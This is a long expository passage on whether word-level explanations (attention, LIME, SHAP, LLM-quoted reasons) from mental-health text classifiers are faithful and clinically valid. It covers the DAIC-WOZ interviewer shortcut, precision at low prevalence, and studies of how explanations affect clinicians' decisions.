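In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients but not attention, to an LSTM that sorted news texts by topic.

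The comparison used the top 11 words from each method, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10 per cent of these words had the same position in both lists. This measure is very strict, since two lists with the same words in the same order would score zero if one were shifted by a single place. The share of words in common, regardless of position, is more informative. It was 61 per cent for the gradient and gradient times input, which agreed relatively well, while two random selections would share about 25 per cent.

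Studies also differ on which methods agree. Krishna and colleagues found that gradient methods agreed more with each other than with LIME or SHAP. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) reports that LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most, while pairs that included integrated gradients or gradient times input agreed least.

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A therapy service that ran several methods on its journals could easily choose the word list that its staff found most convincing.

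Choosing words on which several methods agree is not necessarily safer than relying on one method, because the methods can share an error. LIME and SHAP, for example, may both replace words with the same marker. If that marker pushes the classifier towards "negative", both will underrate "worried" and still agree with each other. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an objection by Neely and colleagues that using agreement as a test assumes that one of the methods is already close to correct.

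Methods can agree even when a network has learned nothing. Chaszczewicz describes an experiment on image classifiers in which many methods highlighted nearly the same parts of a picture whether the network had been trained on correct labels or random ones. The highlights must have reflected the picture or the network's design more than anything the network had learned about the labels. It would be easy to run the same check on journal entries by training a second classifier on shuffled labels and seeing whether "worried" still scores highest.

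### New scores built from attention

Eggen and colleagues tried to make attention more useful by combining it with gradients and Shapley values. For each pair of tokens in BERT, they multiply the attention weight by its gradient, set negative gradients to zero, and average over all layers and heads. The result replaces the model's output in the Shapley calculation, so the method needs only one forward and one backward pass.

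In Eggen and colleagues' most successful version, the value of a set of words is the sum of M from the classification token to each word. Each word therefore contributes the same amount whichever words are already present, so the Shapley calculation adds nothing, as they acknowledge. The improvement over plain attention must come from the gradients.

They judged the scores by masking the top-ranked words and measuring the average fall in the output for the predicted class.

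| Score | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| The same attention × gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention alone did clearly better than random but much worse than the other two. The comparison probably understates SHAP, because the researchers ranked words by the size of their scores, ignoring sign. A word with a large negative SHAP score works against the prediction, so masking it raises the output and reduces the average fall. The attention-based score avoids this problem because it leaves out negative effects.

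Mihaila trained a small network, ExpNet, to turn attention patterns into word scores. For each token, it receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, one in each direction between that token and the classification token for each of 12 heads. It learns to predict which words people would mark as the reason for a label. Mihaila trained it on two of three tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The table shows how well the selected words matched the human marks (F1).

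| Score | Film-review sentiment | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet had the best result on every task. On grammatical errors, however, random selection beat all the established methods, so ExpNet's gain over them means little on that task. The comparison also favoured ExpNet because it could select any number of words, while the other methods had to select a fixed number (three per film-review sentence).

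Mihaila prefers human marks as a standard because deletion tests create unnatural texts. But a program trained on human marks, such as ExpNet, learns what people consider a good reason, which may differ from what BERT used. ExpNet also learned only from texts that BERT had classified correctly. If BERT misclassified a journal entry because of the word "parties", ExpNet might still highlight "worried", and a therapist would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

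Other recent programs also learn to score words, but without using attention. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, trained a network to reproduce LIME and SHAP scores from BERT's word vectors on four tasks, including depression detection. They report more than 92 per cent agreement with the two methods, using a small fraction of the computation. The network also learns any error that LIME or SHAP makes consistently. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, instead trained a program to give high scores to the words whose removal changes the output most.

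| Program | Main standard of comparison |
|---|---|
| Eggen and colleagues | Change in the output when words are masked |
| ExpNet | Words that people marked |
| *PLEX* | LIME and SHAP scores, with a word-removal test |
| *DeepFaith* | Ten measures based on removing or adding parts of the input |

Once trained, the program from Guo and colleagues scores words without access to the classifier. That makes it fast, but if a therapy service updated its classifier, the program's scores would still reflect the old one until someone retrained the program.

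### When a language model names its own reasons

Instead of scoring words, a therapy service could also ask a large language model to label a journal entry and quote the words it based the label on. The quotations are easy to read and can include whole phrases, such as "not worried". But like any explanation a model generates, they may not reflect how the model produced the label.

In medical coding, the passages that a language model quotes as evidence can be very plausible. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) reports that more than 98 per cent of the evidence a model quoted appeared word for word in the patient's record. The best version's quotations overlapped with human-marked passages in 74.5 per cent of cases, but the two shared more than half of their combined words in only 54.2 per cent. These figures do not show whether the quoted words changed the model's answer.

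Li and colleagues also found that language models selected evidence that closely matched what people had marked. But their prompts supplied the code and asked for supporting passages, so the passages supported a decision the model had not made. They tested faithfulness only for attention-based classifiers, by keeping or removing the highlighted words.

A researcher could use a similar test to check the reasons a language model gives for its labels, without access to its internals. Suppose the model labels an entry "negative" and gives the word "worried" as its reason. The researcher replaces "worried" with a neutral word and asks for a label again in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer can't affect the new one. Replacing other words in the same way provides a comparison, and repeating each request shows how much the answers vary by chance. If replacing "worried" changes the label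 more often than replacing other words does, "worried" affected the answer. If it doesn't, the word may have had no effect, or the entry may contain enough other signs of distress to get the same label.

The researcher should also change words that do not appear in the model's stated reasons. If replacing "husband" with "wife" changes the label, those reasons left out something that influenced it, however sensible they sounded.

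## Whether the words reflect the patient's condition

Suppose tests show that the journal classifier relies on "worried", because replacing the word with a neutral one lowers the probability of "negative" in most entries. A high score for "worried" is then faithful to the model. But the model learned to predict how annotators label an entry, so the score shows only which words lead to that label. Showing that "worried" is also a sign of the patient's anxiety would require evidence of construct validity, meaning that a measure reflects the psychological state it is said to measure.

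### Why a faithful score may reveal little about the writer

The annotators of the therapy journals saw only the text, and they often disagreed even about its valence. Negativity and anxiety can also occur separately in a text. In *Discourse-Level Representations can Improve Prediction of Degree of Anxiety*, Juhng, Matero and colleagues (2023) compared the Facebook posts of 12,489 people with their answers to five questions about how easily they worry or get stressed. After a correction for measurement error, predictions from a list of positive and negative words correlated only 0.11 with the answers. The best model, which also represented whole sentences and the relations between clauses, reached 0.47. A word list can miss the anxiety in the paper's example, "I'm sick. Now I'm going to miss my classes and fail them all," because the writer expects a catastrophe but uses no word for worry.

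The writing task also affects which words people use. A patient who keeps a worry log for TAO Connect will probably write "worried" whether the worry is mild or severe. O'Dea and colleagues asked the same adults to describe an event that had affected their mood that day and, on another occasion, to persuade a friend to join them on an amazing holiday. The word categories related to depression differed between tasks, and none was consistently related to symptoms. The relation can even differ between two memories from the same person. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* (2026) found it only when people recalled something bad.

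People in therapy also pick up its vocabulary. A patient who has just finished a lesson on anxiety may write "anxious" where she used to write "stressed", although she feels the same. The stage of treatment can create false signals too. Burkhardt, Pullmann and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing emotion feature extraction approaches for predicting depression and anxiety*, studied messages from Talkspace, a platform where clients and therapists write to each other. They left out messages from before treatment began because clients were being matched with a therapist at the same time as their symptoms tended to be worst. A model trained on those messages could have learned to predict severe illness from talk about finding a therapist.

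### Sentiment in therapy sessions and reported distress

Negative language is nevertheless linked to distress. Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration*, analysed 751 recorded online sessions between 94 clients and 11 therapists, most of them trainees. Before each session, clients filled in the OQ-45, a questionnaire about the past week. Total scores range from 0 to 180, and 64 or more indicates clinically significant distress.

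A classifier based on BERT gave every utterance a value from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The researchers then averaged each speaker's values over that person's speaking time. The table shows how these averages correlated with the questionnaire.

| OQ-45 score | Client's sentiment | Therapist's sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −0.31 | −0.02 |
| Symptom distress | −0.34 | −0.04 |
| Interpersonal relations | −0.20 | −0.01 |
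| Social role | −0.19 | 0.05 |

As expected, clients who reported more distress spoke more negatively. But the correlation of −0.31 explains only about 10 per cent (0.31²) of the variation in the total score, and the figure for symptom distress is 12 per cent. If both measures have roughly bell-shaped distributions, the more negative of two randomly chosen sessions has the higher distress score about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

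The therapists' language did not correlate with distress. Faust and colleagues argue that the client's score therefore reflects the client's feelings and not just the topic of the session, because painful topics alone would have made the therapist's language more negative too. This is some evidence, but therapists learn to answer painful disclosures with encouragement. Their language was much more positive than their clients' on average, so it may be a poor measure of how painful the topic was.

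The OQ-45 also produces a colour-coded alert that compares a client's progress with what therapists would expect. White means that the client is functioning normally, green that progress is adequate, yellow that it is too slow, and red that the client may drop out or have a bad outcome. One version of the alert uses rules written by clinicians, and the other uses recovery curves estimated from data. Clients' average sentiment differed between the colours in both versions (p < 0.001). It was lowest for red with the recovery curves but lowest for yellow with the clinicians' rules, so more negative language did not always mean a higher risk.

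A difference in averages also doesn't show how many clients at risk a cutoff would find, or how many false alarms it would cause. Burkhardt and colleagues report such figures for messages from more than 6,500 Talkspace clients. Their best model for anxiety combined counts of emotion words with emotions detected by BERT. It found 38 per cent of the two-week periods in which a client scored 10 or more on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire, and 57 per cent of its positive predictions were correct. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.66, close to the 0.64 that Teferra and Rose obtained from speeches.

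In the same data, when anxiety words such as "worried" made up one percentage point more of a client's messages, the GAD-7 score was 0.73 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 21. One percentage point is a lot for such a narrow category. But a single "worried" makes up 2.6 per cent of a 39-word journal entry, so one entry is very weak evidence of the writer's score.

### Markers that shift between settings

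If a word category directly reflected a condition, its relation to that condition should be similar wherever people speak or write. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (Yeh, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this holds in five collections of English and Chinese recordings. LIWC, short for Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, is word-counting software.

Their main experiment asked whether word categories help classifiers that already use modern numerical representations of a person's speech and text. They added each person's true category counts to such a classifier and measured the change in macro F1. Then they replaced the true counts with three kinds of substitute:

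- Rotated counts mix the categories into new combinations. These keep most of the information, but no number stands for "anxiety" or "negation" any more.
- Shuffled counts are the real profile of a different person.
- Random counts draw each category's value separately, so they look realistic one at a time but do not form a real person's profile.

If true counts outperform shuffled ones, the gain comes from information about the right person rather than from extra numbers alone. If they outperform rotated ones, the classifier benefits from the categories being in their original form. The researchers ran the comparisons with two sets of speech and text features. Adding the true counts changed macro F1 by 0.002 with one set and by −0.008 with the other. The differences between true and substitute counts ranged from −0.003 to 0.024, and none of the eight comparisons was significant after correction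 for multiple tests.

However, the experiment could hardly have produced a significant result. Yeh and colleagues treated each collection as one observation, and with five observations their test cannot give a p-value below 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. So the word categories may well contain information about depression. The experiment shows that they added little, and not consistently, to the information the classifiers already had.

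In a separate analysis, the researchers compared the words of depressed and non-depressed participants directly. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Positive values in the table mean that depressed participants used the words more. "Negative affect" is the average of the results for sadness, anxiety, anger and negative emotion in general.

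| Collection | Setting | Median length in tokens | Negative affect | Anxiety words | "I", "me", "my" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | English, virtual interviewer | 1,293 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| E-DAIC | English, virtual interviewer | 849 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| EATD | Chinese, short recorded tasks | 68 | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| MODMA | Chinese, clinical recordings | 641 | 0.11 | 0.14 | −0.18 |
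| PDCH | Chinese, psychiatric consultations | 1,855 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The difference in negative-affect words is clear in DAIC-WOZ, where the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.25 to 0.68. In EATD, the interval runs from −0.33 to 0.10, which does not establish a reversal, since depressed participants may have used slightly fewer such words, slightly more or the same number. The EATD texts are very short, only 30 of the 162 participants counted as depressed, and the collections also differ in language, task and definition of depression. These data cannot show which of these differences matters. The difference in negations also varied between collections, from 0.09 in E-DAIC to 0.98 in MODMA.

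The size of the shift may matter more than its cause to someone who wants to use a word list in a new service. A psychologist who knew only the English interviews would expect anxiety words to be among the best signs of depression, but in EATD they would have been useless.

### Race, language and age

Markers of depression can also differ between groups who write in the same language on the same website. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, collected Facebook posts and depression questionnaires from 868 people in the United States. Half were Black and half White, matched by age and gender. Frequent use of "I", "me" and "my" is one of the best-known markers of depression. White participants with more severe depression used these words more often, but Black participants used them at about the same rate however severe their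 symptoms were.

Rai and colleagues also identified 23 topics of negative emotion that were related to depression in the whole sample. For five of them, including self-criticism ("mess", "wreck") and worthlessness ("worthless", "crap"), the relation differed significantly by race and was present only among White participants. The relation did not differ significantly for the other 18, although a sample of this size could miss small differences.

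They then trained models to predict depression scores from each group's posts and tested them on both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported scores.

| Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Adding training data from Black participants, the usual remedy for poor performance in a group, made no difference here, since both models explained less than 2 per cent of the variation among them. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may show in other features, such as tone of voice, or may not show in these participants' language at all. Shickel and colleagues did not break down their journal results by race, so nobody knows whether "worried" means the same thing for all of TAO Connect's patients.

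"I" also fails as a marter of depression in several other languages. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* (2025) found no relation between first-person words and the severity of depression in Korean patients with bipolar disorder, perhaps because Korean speakers often omit the subject. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* gives a similar explanation for Chinese posts.

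Negative-emotion words such as "worried" and "anxious" are better evidence of a patient's condition than first-person words such as "I". Korean patients used negative-emotion words more when they were depressed. In *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* (2026), Turkish adolescents completed unfinished sentences, and their use of negative-emotion words had correlations of 0.31, 0.35 and 0.36 with depressive symptoms at three clinics. Their use of first-person words had no correlation with those symptoms. *Neural correlates of depression-related smartphone language use in adolescents* reports a weaker relation for negative-emotion words in what teenagers typed on their phones, with a standardised coefficient of 0.23. Even the highest correlation, 0.36, leaves 87 per cent of the variation in symptoms unexplained.

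### A shortcut in the DAIC-WOZ interviews

A classifier can also predict a condition accurately from features unrelated to how patients express it. Such a feature is called a shortcut, and the best-documented example in mental-health text comes from the DAIC-WOZ interviews. In these interviews, an animated interviewer called Ellie talks with participants about their lives, while a person in another room chooses what she says from 191 prepared prompts. A questionnaire determines which participants count as depressed.

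Many researchers had trained classifiers on the whole conversation, and some had argued that Ellie's questions give useful context for the answers. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained one set of models on the participants' words alone and another on Ellie's words alone. Each set had a Longformer and a graph network, which links each interview to the words it contains. The table shows their macro F1 on 35 interviews kept out of training.

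| Text used | Longformer | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Participant only | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Ellie only | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Both models must predict "depressed" | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Remarkably, the models could identify depressed participants from Ellie's side of the interviews alone. With only 35 interviews, the gap between 0.85 and 0.88 could come down to one person. Judged by accuracy, the combined approach was a success. Its score of 0.90 was the highest anyone had reported for this collection using only text.

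Burdisso and colleagues found what had gone wrong by looking at individual words. The graph network gives each word, as well as each interview, a probability of belonging to the depressed group. They marked every word that the network associated more with depression than with its absence, and plotted where these words occurred in each interview. The words were spread throughout the participants' speech, but in Ellie's speech they fell in a narrow band, mostly after the halfway point, where she asks about past mental-health problems.

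In one interview, the network relied on just four of Ellie's questions. It ignored "have you been diagnosed with depression", which she may ask anyone, and used the more specific questions she asks after a participant says yes. A question such as "do you still go to therapy now" reveals that earlier answer. The network had learned to recognise how the person controlling Ellie reacted to depressed participants, so it would fail in a clinic where every patient gets the same questions.

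The researchers then tested this explanation. A Longformer that received only the second half of Ellie's prompts still scored 0.84, while one that received only the first half scored 0.60.

This case is the strongest argument for producing word-level evidence. The comparison between speakers had shown that something in the prompts revealed the answer, and the marked words led the researchers to the questions responsible. The word scores only had to point to a suspicious pattern that someone could test, not explain every prediction perfectly. Finding no suspicious words would have been much less informative, since a network can rely on words that an explanation does not highlight.

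Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the comparison on other interviews. In an Italian collection, a Longformer scored 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participants'. The graph network concentrated on questions about family, work and the past week. On the separate DAIC-WOZ test set, the graph network did slightly better with Ellie's words than with participants' (0.62 against 0.59), but the Longformer did much worse (0.53 against 0.68). The earlier scores probably overstated how well the shortcut works on new interviews, because the researchers had chosen the best version of each model using the same interviews on which they reported its score.

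Leaving out the interviewer's words may not remove the problem entirely, because a participant whom Ellie asks about therapy will still talk about it. Yeh and colleagues analyzed only what participants said and found that depressed participants in DAIC-WOZ used more health-related words than the others (d = 0.49). Some of that difference may come from the questions Ellie asked them.

In therapy journals, the exercise a patient is working on could help a classifier predict the label, as an interviewer's questions could in an interview. If entries from a worry log are nearly always negative and entries from a relaxation log rarely are, a classifier can predict valence well by recognising the log. The words "strangers" and "situation" in the 2017 word table look as if they could come from an exercise on social anxiety. Comparing entries written for the same exercise would show whether the classifier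 can still tell negative entries from the rest.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

Nearly all of this evidence is about differences between people, such as whether those who use more anxiety words are more anxious than those who use fewer. But a therapist who follows a patient through treatment needs to know whether that patient is more anxious than usual when she uses more anxiety words than usual. The two relations can have opposite signs, as in this invented example.

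| | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, anxiety words | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Patient A, anxiety score | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Patient B, anxiety words | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Patient B, anxiety score | 14 | 13 | 12 |

Patient B uses more anxiety words than patient A and is more anxious. Across all six observations, the correlation between anxiety and the use of anxiety words is 0.72. But both patients use more anxiety words as they improve, perhaps because they are learning to name worries they used to avoid. A program that had learned this correlation would predict that both patients were getting worse.

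Researchers can separate the two relations by splitting each measurement into the person's own average and the deviation from it:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β_B x̄ᵢ + β_W (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ) + uᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is how often person i used the words at time j, x̄ᵢ is that person's average, and yᵢⱼ is the symptom score. uᵢ allows each person's scores to be generally higher or lower, and εᵢⱼ is the remaining error. β_B describes differences between people, which matters for screening, while treatment monitoring depends on β_W, which describes changes within a person.

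The correlation of −0.31 from Faust and colleagues mixes differences between clients with changes within a client, because it pools up to 32 sessions from the same client with sessions from other clients. They found almost the same correlation among clients with five or fewer sessions, which suggests that the result was not due to a few clients who attended often. But the correlation does not show whether a client's language becomes more positive as that client improves.

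The analysis by Burkhardt and colleagues includes a term for each patient but does not split the word counts in this way. Their models explained about 77 per cent of the variation in depression scores, even the one that used expressions of curiosity, which had no significant relation to depression. Almost all of the explained variation must therefore come from the patient terms, meaning that people who were depressed at one assessment tended to be depressed at the next. The researchers note that they did not test whether changes in emotion words follow changes in symptoms.

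Earlier research summarised by Carlier and colleagues repeatedly found that people with more pleasant feelings used more positive and fewer negative emotion words than other people, and that individuals did the same when they felt better. *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes* (Vartiainen, Hull and Nook, 2026), the largest study of changes during therapy, covers 6,229 Talkspace clients who received questionnaires about depression and anxiety every three weeks. The researchers used 13 methods to calculate the average sentiment of each client's messages between two questionnaires, and compared it with the client's next score. They developed their approach on 3,729 clients and registered their hypotheses before analysing the other 2,500.

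Clients wrote more positively as therapy went on, and more positive language came before an improvement in symptoms. Most of the 13 methods gave similar results. Methods that score single words, and that treat positive and negative words separately, tended to be the most consistent for changes within a person. This is encouraging for word lists, although these methods use fixed dictionaries rather than attention weights.

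The analysis of whether language changes before symptoms was exploratory. The average combined symptom score fell from 22.2 to 15.2 during the study, and any two things that change steadily during treatment will appear related. Sentiment is useful for monitoring only if it predicts changes in symptoms beyond this shared trend. Vartiainen and colleagues also included only clients who completed at least three questionnaires over six weeks or more. This excludes clients who gave up early, whom a therapy service would most like to identify.

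A marker of current symptoms may also fail to predict later ones. In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* (2024), people who wrote about themselves in a less self-focused and present-focused way had slightly fewer depressive symptoms at the time (correlations of −0.16 and −0.11 in two studies). This measure did not predict later symptoms once the researchers controlled for current ones. The sentiment of the same short texts did predict later symptoms, but human readers had rated that sentiment.

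Comparing a person with herself helps with monitoring only if the comparison is over time. In *Screening anxiety via contrastive autobiographical recall*, Shahid, Tayarani Najaran and colleagues (2026) asked 156 people to describe a good and a bad memory in one recording, and used the difference in language between the two to predict anxiety. Their program was right for 70 per cent of people, while calling everyone "not anxious" would have been right for 65 per cent. Each person took part only once, so the study could not test whether the difference shrinks when someone recovers.

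Changes in a patient's words over time are hard to interpret in a programme like TAO Connect, where patients move from one exercise to the next. If a patient writes "worried" in eight entries in March and two in May, her anxiety may have eased, or she may have finished the worry log and started the relaxation log. To tell which, a therapist would need her answers to the same prompt and a questionnaire score from both months.

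## Checks to pass before clinical use

Before a therapy service highlights words in patients' journals, it needs to know whether the classifier works on its own patients, whether the highlighted words affect the classifier's output, and whether therapists make better decisions when they see the highlights. The table orders the checks so that a service can stop early, because there is no point in paying for a user study if the classifier fails on the service's patients.

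No published standard contains the whole sequence of checks. In the last column, "published" means existing guidance already calls for this type of evidence, and "proposed" means the check follows from the research on attention, negation and symptoms.

| Step | Data needed | Measure | What failure means | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the use and the claim | A description of who sees the output and what they do next | A claim about the words that a test could refute | No later result can count as a success | Published |
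| 2. Test at a new site | Several hundred newly labelled entries from new patients | Recall, false-positive rate, precision | Retrain, change the alert threshold or stop | Published |
| 3. Test the word scores | The trained classifier and several copies trained from other seeds | Effect of deleting top words rather than random ones, loss with uniform attention, stability across seeds | Do not present the words as reasons | Proposed |
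| 4. Run negation pairs | A few hundred pairs of each type, plus edited real entries | Change in the score for "negative" | Retrain, or stop highlighting negations | Proposed |
| 5. Test by patient group | Enough entries from each group | The measures from steps 2 to 4 for each group | Do not use the tool for that group | Published for predictions, proposed for words |
| 6. Compare with a clinical instrument | Entries and questionnaires from the same weeks | Agreement with changes in each patient's symptoms | Describe the output only as the tone of a text | Proposed |
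| 7. Study the users | Therapists randomly assigned to different displays | Correct decisions when the classifier is right and when it is wrong | Leave out the highlights | Published |
| 8. Monitor after release | Regular random samples of flagged and unflagged entries | Changes in error rates and top words | Pause the alerts and repeat the earlier steps | Published |

### Fixing the use and the claim

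A usable description might be: "When the classifier labels an entry negative, a therapist reads it within one working day. The highlighted words are those whose removal would lower the classifier's score the most." The second sentence is a claim about the classifier, so steps 3 to 5 can test it. A service also needs step 6 if it wants to tell therapists that the highlighted words are signs of anxiety.

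Developers who only want to find shortcuts need less evidence, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to run another test. A therapist who trusts the same list of highly weighted words might misjudge a patient.

The service should also set its pass marks before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever figures it gets. For example, it could require that at least 60 per cent of alerts are correct and that the classifier finds at least 80 per cent of negative entries.

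### How precision falls when negative entries are rare

Shickel and colleagues acknowledge that their journals came from one institution and that the mix of labels may not reflect other populations. That mix strongly affects how reliable an alert is. Of 1,000 entries like theirs, 635 would be negative, and the classifier, with a recall of 0.84, would find 533. Since 92 per cent of its negative predictions were correct, it would also wrongly flag about 46 of the other 365 entries, a false-positive rate of 12.7 per cent.

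If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of entries that are negative, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The table applies this formula to services with fewer negative entries.

| Share of negative entries | Correct alerts per 1,000 entries | False alerts per 1,000 entries | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.5% | 533 | 46 | 92% |
| 30% | 252 | 89 | 74% |
| 10% | 84 | 114 | 42% |
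| 1% | 8 | 126 | 6% |

At 10 per cent, a share that a general wellbeing app might have, more than half of the same classifier's alerts are false. This calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate carry over to the new site, which they may not. People who are not in therapy may write plain reports of their day more often, and these could be easier or harder to classify than the training entries. Step 2 therefore needs newly labelled entries as well as this formula.

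Highlighted words would not help a therapist tell the 84 correct alerts from the 114 false ones. A false alert also has a most heavily highlighted word, and if that word is "worried", the alert will look justified. Telling therapists that only about four in ten alerts at their site are right would be more useful. They should also see the whole entry, since 39 words take only a few seconds to read.

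The service could raise the threshold for an alert. To reach a precision of 70 per cent while still finding 60 per cent of the negative entries, it would need to cut the false-positive rate to about 3 per cent. The published results don't show whether the classifier can do that.

### Testing the words, and testing them by group

Good results at the new site would not show that the highlighted words are trustworthy. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) makes this point about language models that answer medical questions. It argues that an explanation should be stable, name things that affect the answer, and hold up when the text is reworded without changing its meaning, and that accuracy measures none of these. Step 3 already tests the first two, and a rewording test is easy to add. If "I was really worried" and "I was very worried" get the same label but different top words, the highlights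 depend on details that no therapist would consider important.

If a classifier with uniform attention performs as well at the new site as one with learned attention, the service could use the simpler classifier and score each word's importance by another method.

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a checklist for explanations shown to clinicians, recommends comparing the main contributing features in correct and incorrect predictions. A service could list the top words separately for correct alerts, false alerts, missed negative entries and entries it correctly did not flag. If "worried" tops the lists for both correct and false alerts, highlighting it doesn't help therapists spot mistakes. The checklist warns that such overlap is possible.

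Each patient group needs its own results because the relation between words and symptoms can differ by race, language and age. The same model's explanations can also be less reliable for one group than for another. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* found this with attention-based explanations from a program that rates surgeons' skill. For needle handling, the explanations' reliability score was about 0.54 for surgeons operating on smaller prostates and 0.47 for those operating on larger ones.

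This step is difficult for small groups. To measure a false-positive rate of 13 per cent to within 5 percentage points, a service needs about 175 non-negative entries from the group, and more if a few patients wrote most of them. A service that cannot collect that many should say that it doesn't know how well the tool works for that group.

### Comparing alerts with a questionnaire

The OQ-45 distress questionnaire is a practical standard for step 6 because clients can complete it every week. Faust and colleagues explain that a change of 14 points or more is larger than measurement error would normally produce. A service could count how many clients whose scores rose by at least 14 points also triggered more alerts than usual, and how many clients with stable scores did too.

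The alerts should then be compared with a simple alternative, such as predicting each client's next score from the last one. If the journals add nothing to that prediction, a service that already collects questionnaires has little reason to analyse the journals. They could still be useful where clients often skip questionnaires. Faust and colleagues mention this as an advantage of measuring sentiment in sessions, since clients don't have to fill in anything.

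### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

People often argue for explanations by saying that clinicians who see why a program made a prediction can catch its errors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions the clinicians saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat-map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

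| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without heat-map | Change in accuracy with heat-map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. The biased models' heat-maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, so an attentive reader could have noticed the problem. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw the heat-maps. This was not significantly different from the group without heat-maps (95 per cent interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better), so a modest benefit remains possible.

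*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop to argue that developers should verify models instead of explaining them. The drop is evidence that the heat-maps failed to prevent harm from a biased model, but not that they caused it, because clinicians without heat-maps had a slightly larger drop.

A written explanation can make an AI's prediction more persuasive, even when the prediction is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles, first alone and then with AI, or the other way round. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 images each person saw. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with an explanation written by a language model and by 8.6 with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the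 explanation and by 14.6 without it.

These figures make it possible to estimate how accurate an AI must be before such explanations help. If the AI is right with probability p, the average change in accuracy is

with explanation: 13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

bare prediction: 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

At p = 10/12, people gain 7.7 points with explanations and 4.7 without, close to what Xu and colleagues measured overall. Explanations give better results than the prediction alone only if p is above about 0.58. If p were 0.42, like the precision of the journal alerts at a site where 10 per cent of entries are negative, people would lose 6.6 points with explanations and 4.9 without. This is only an illustration, because people may trust an AI less once they notice frequent mistakes, and judging moles is very different from reading a journal. But it is a reason to be cautious about showing highlighted words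 to patients, who are usually not experts either.

Doctors were harder to mislead. Xu and colleagues found that 153 primary care physicians, working on a more difficult task, benefited from AI with written explanations whether or not the AI was right. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), however, accuracy rose by 17.7 per cent with explanations and by 25.8 per cent with the prediction alone, though the difference was not significant. The explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. In both groups, people did worse with incorrect AI advice if they saw it before making their own judgement.

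### Underlined sentences in autism records

The study closest to highlighted journals used children's medical records. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a program that underlines sentences describing behaviour relevant to autism, such as "He does not interact much with other children". It matches each sentence to diagnostic criteria and suggests a diagnosis by counting the criteria it finds. The suggestion is therefore based on the underlined sentences, but we can't assume that a classifier's prediction is based on the words with high attention weights.

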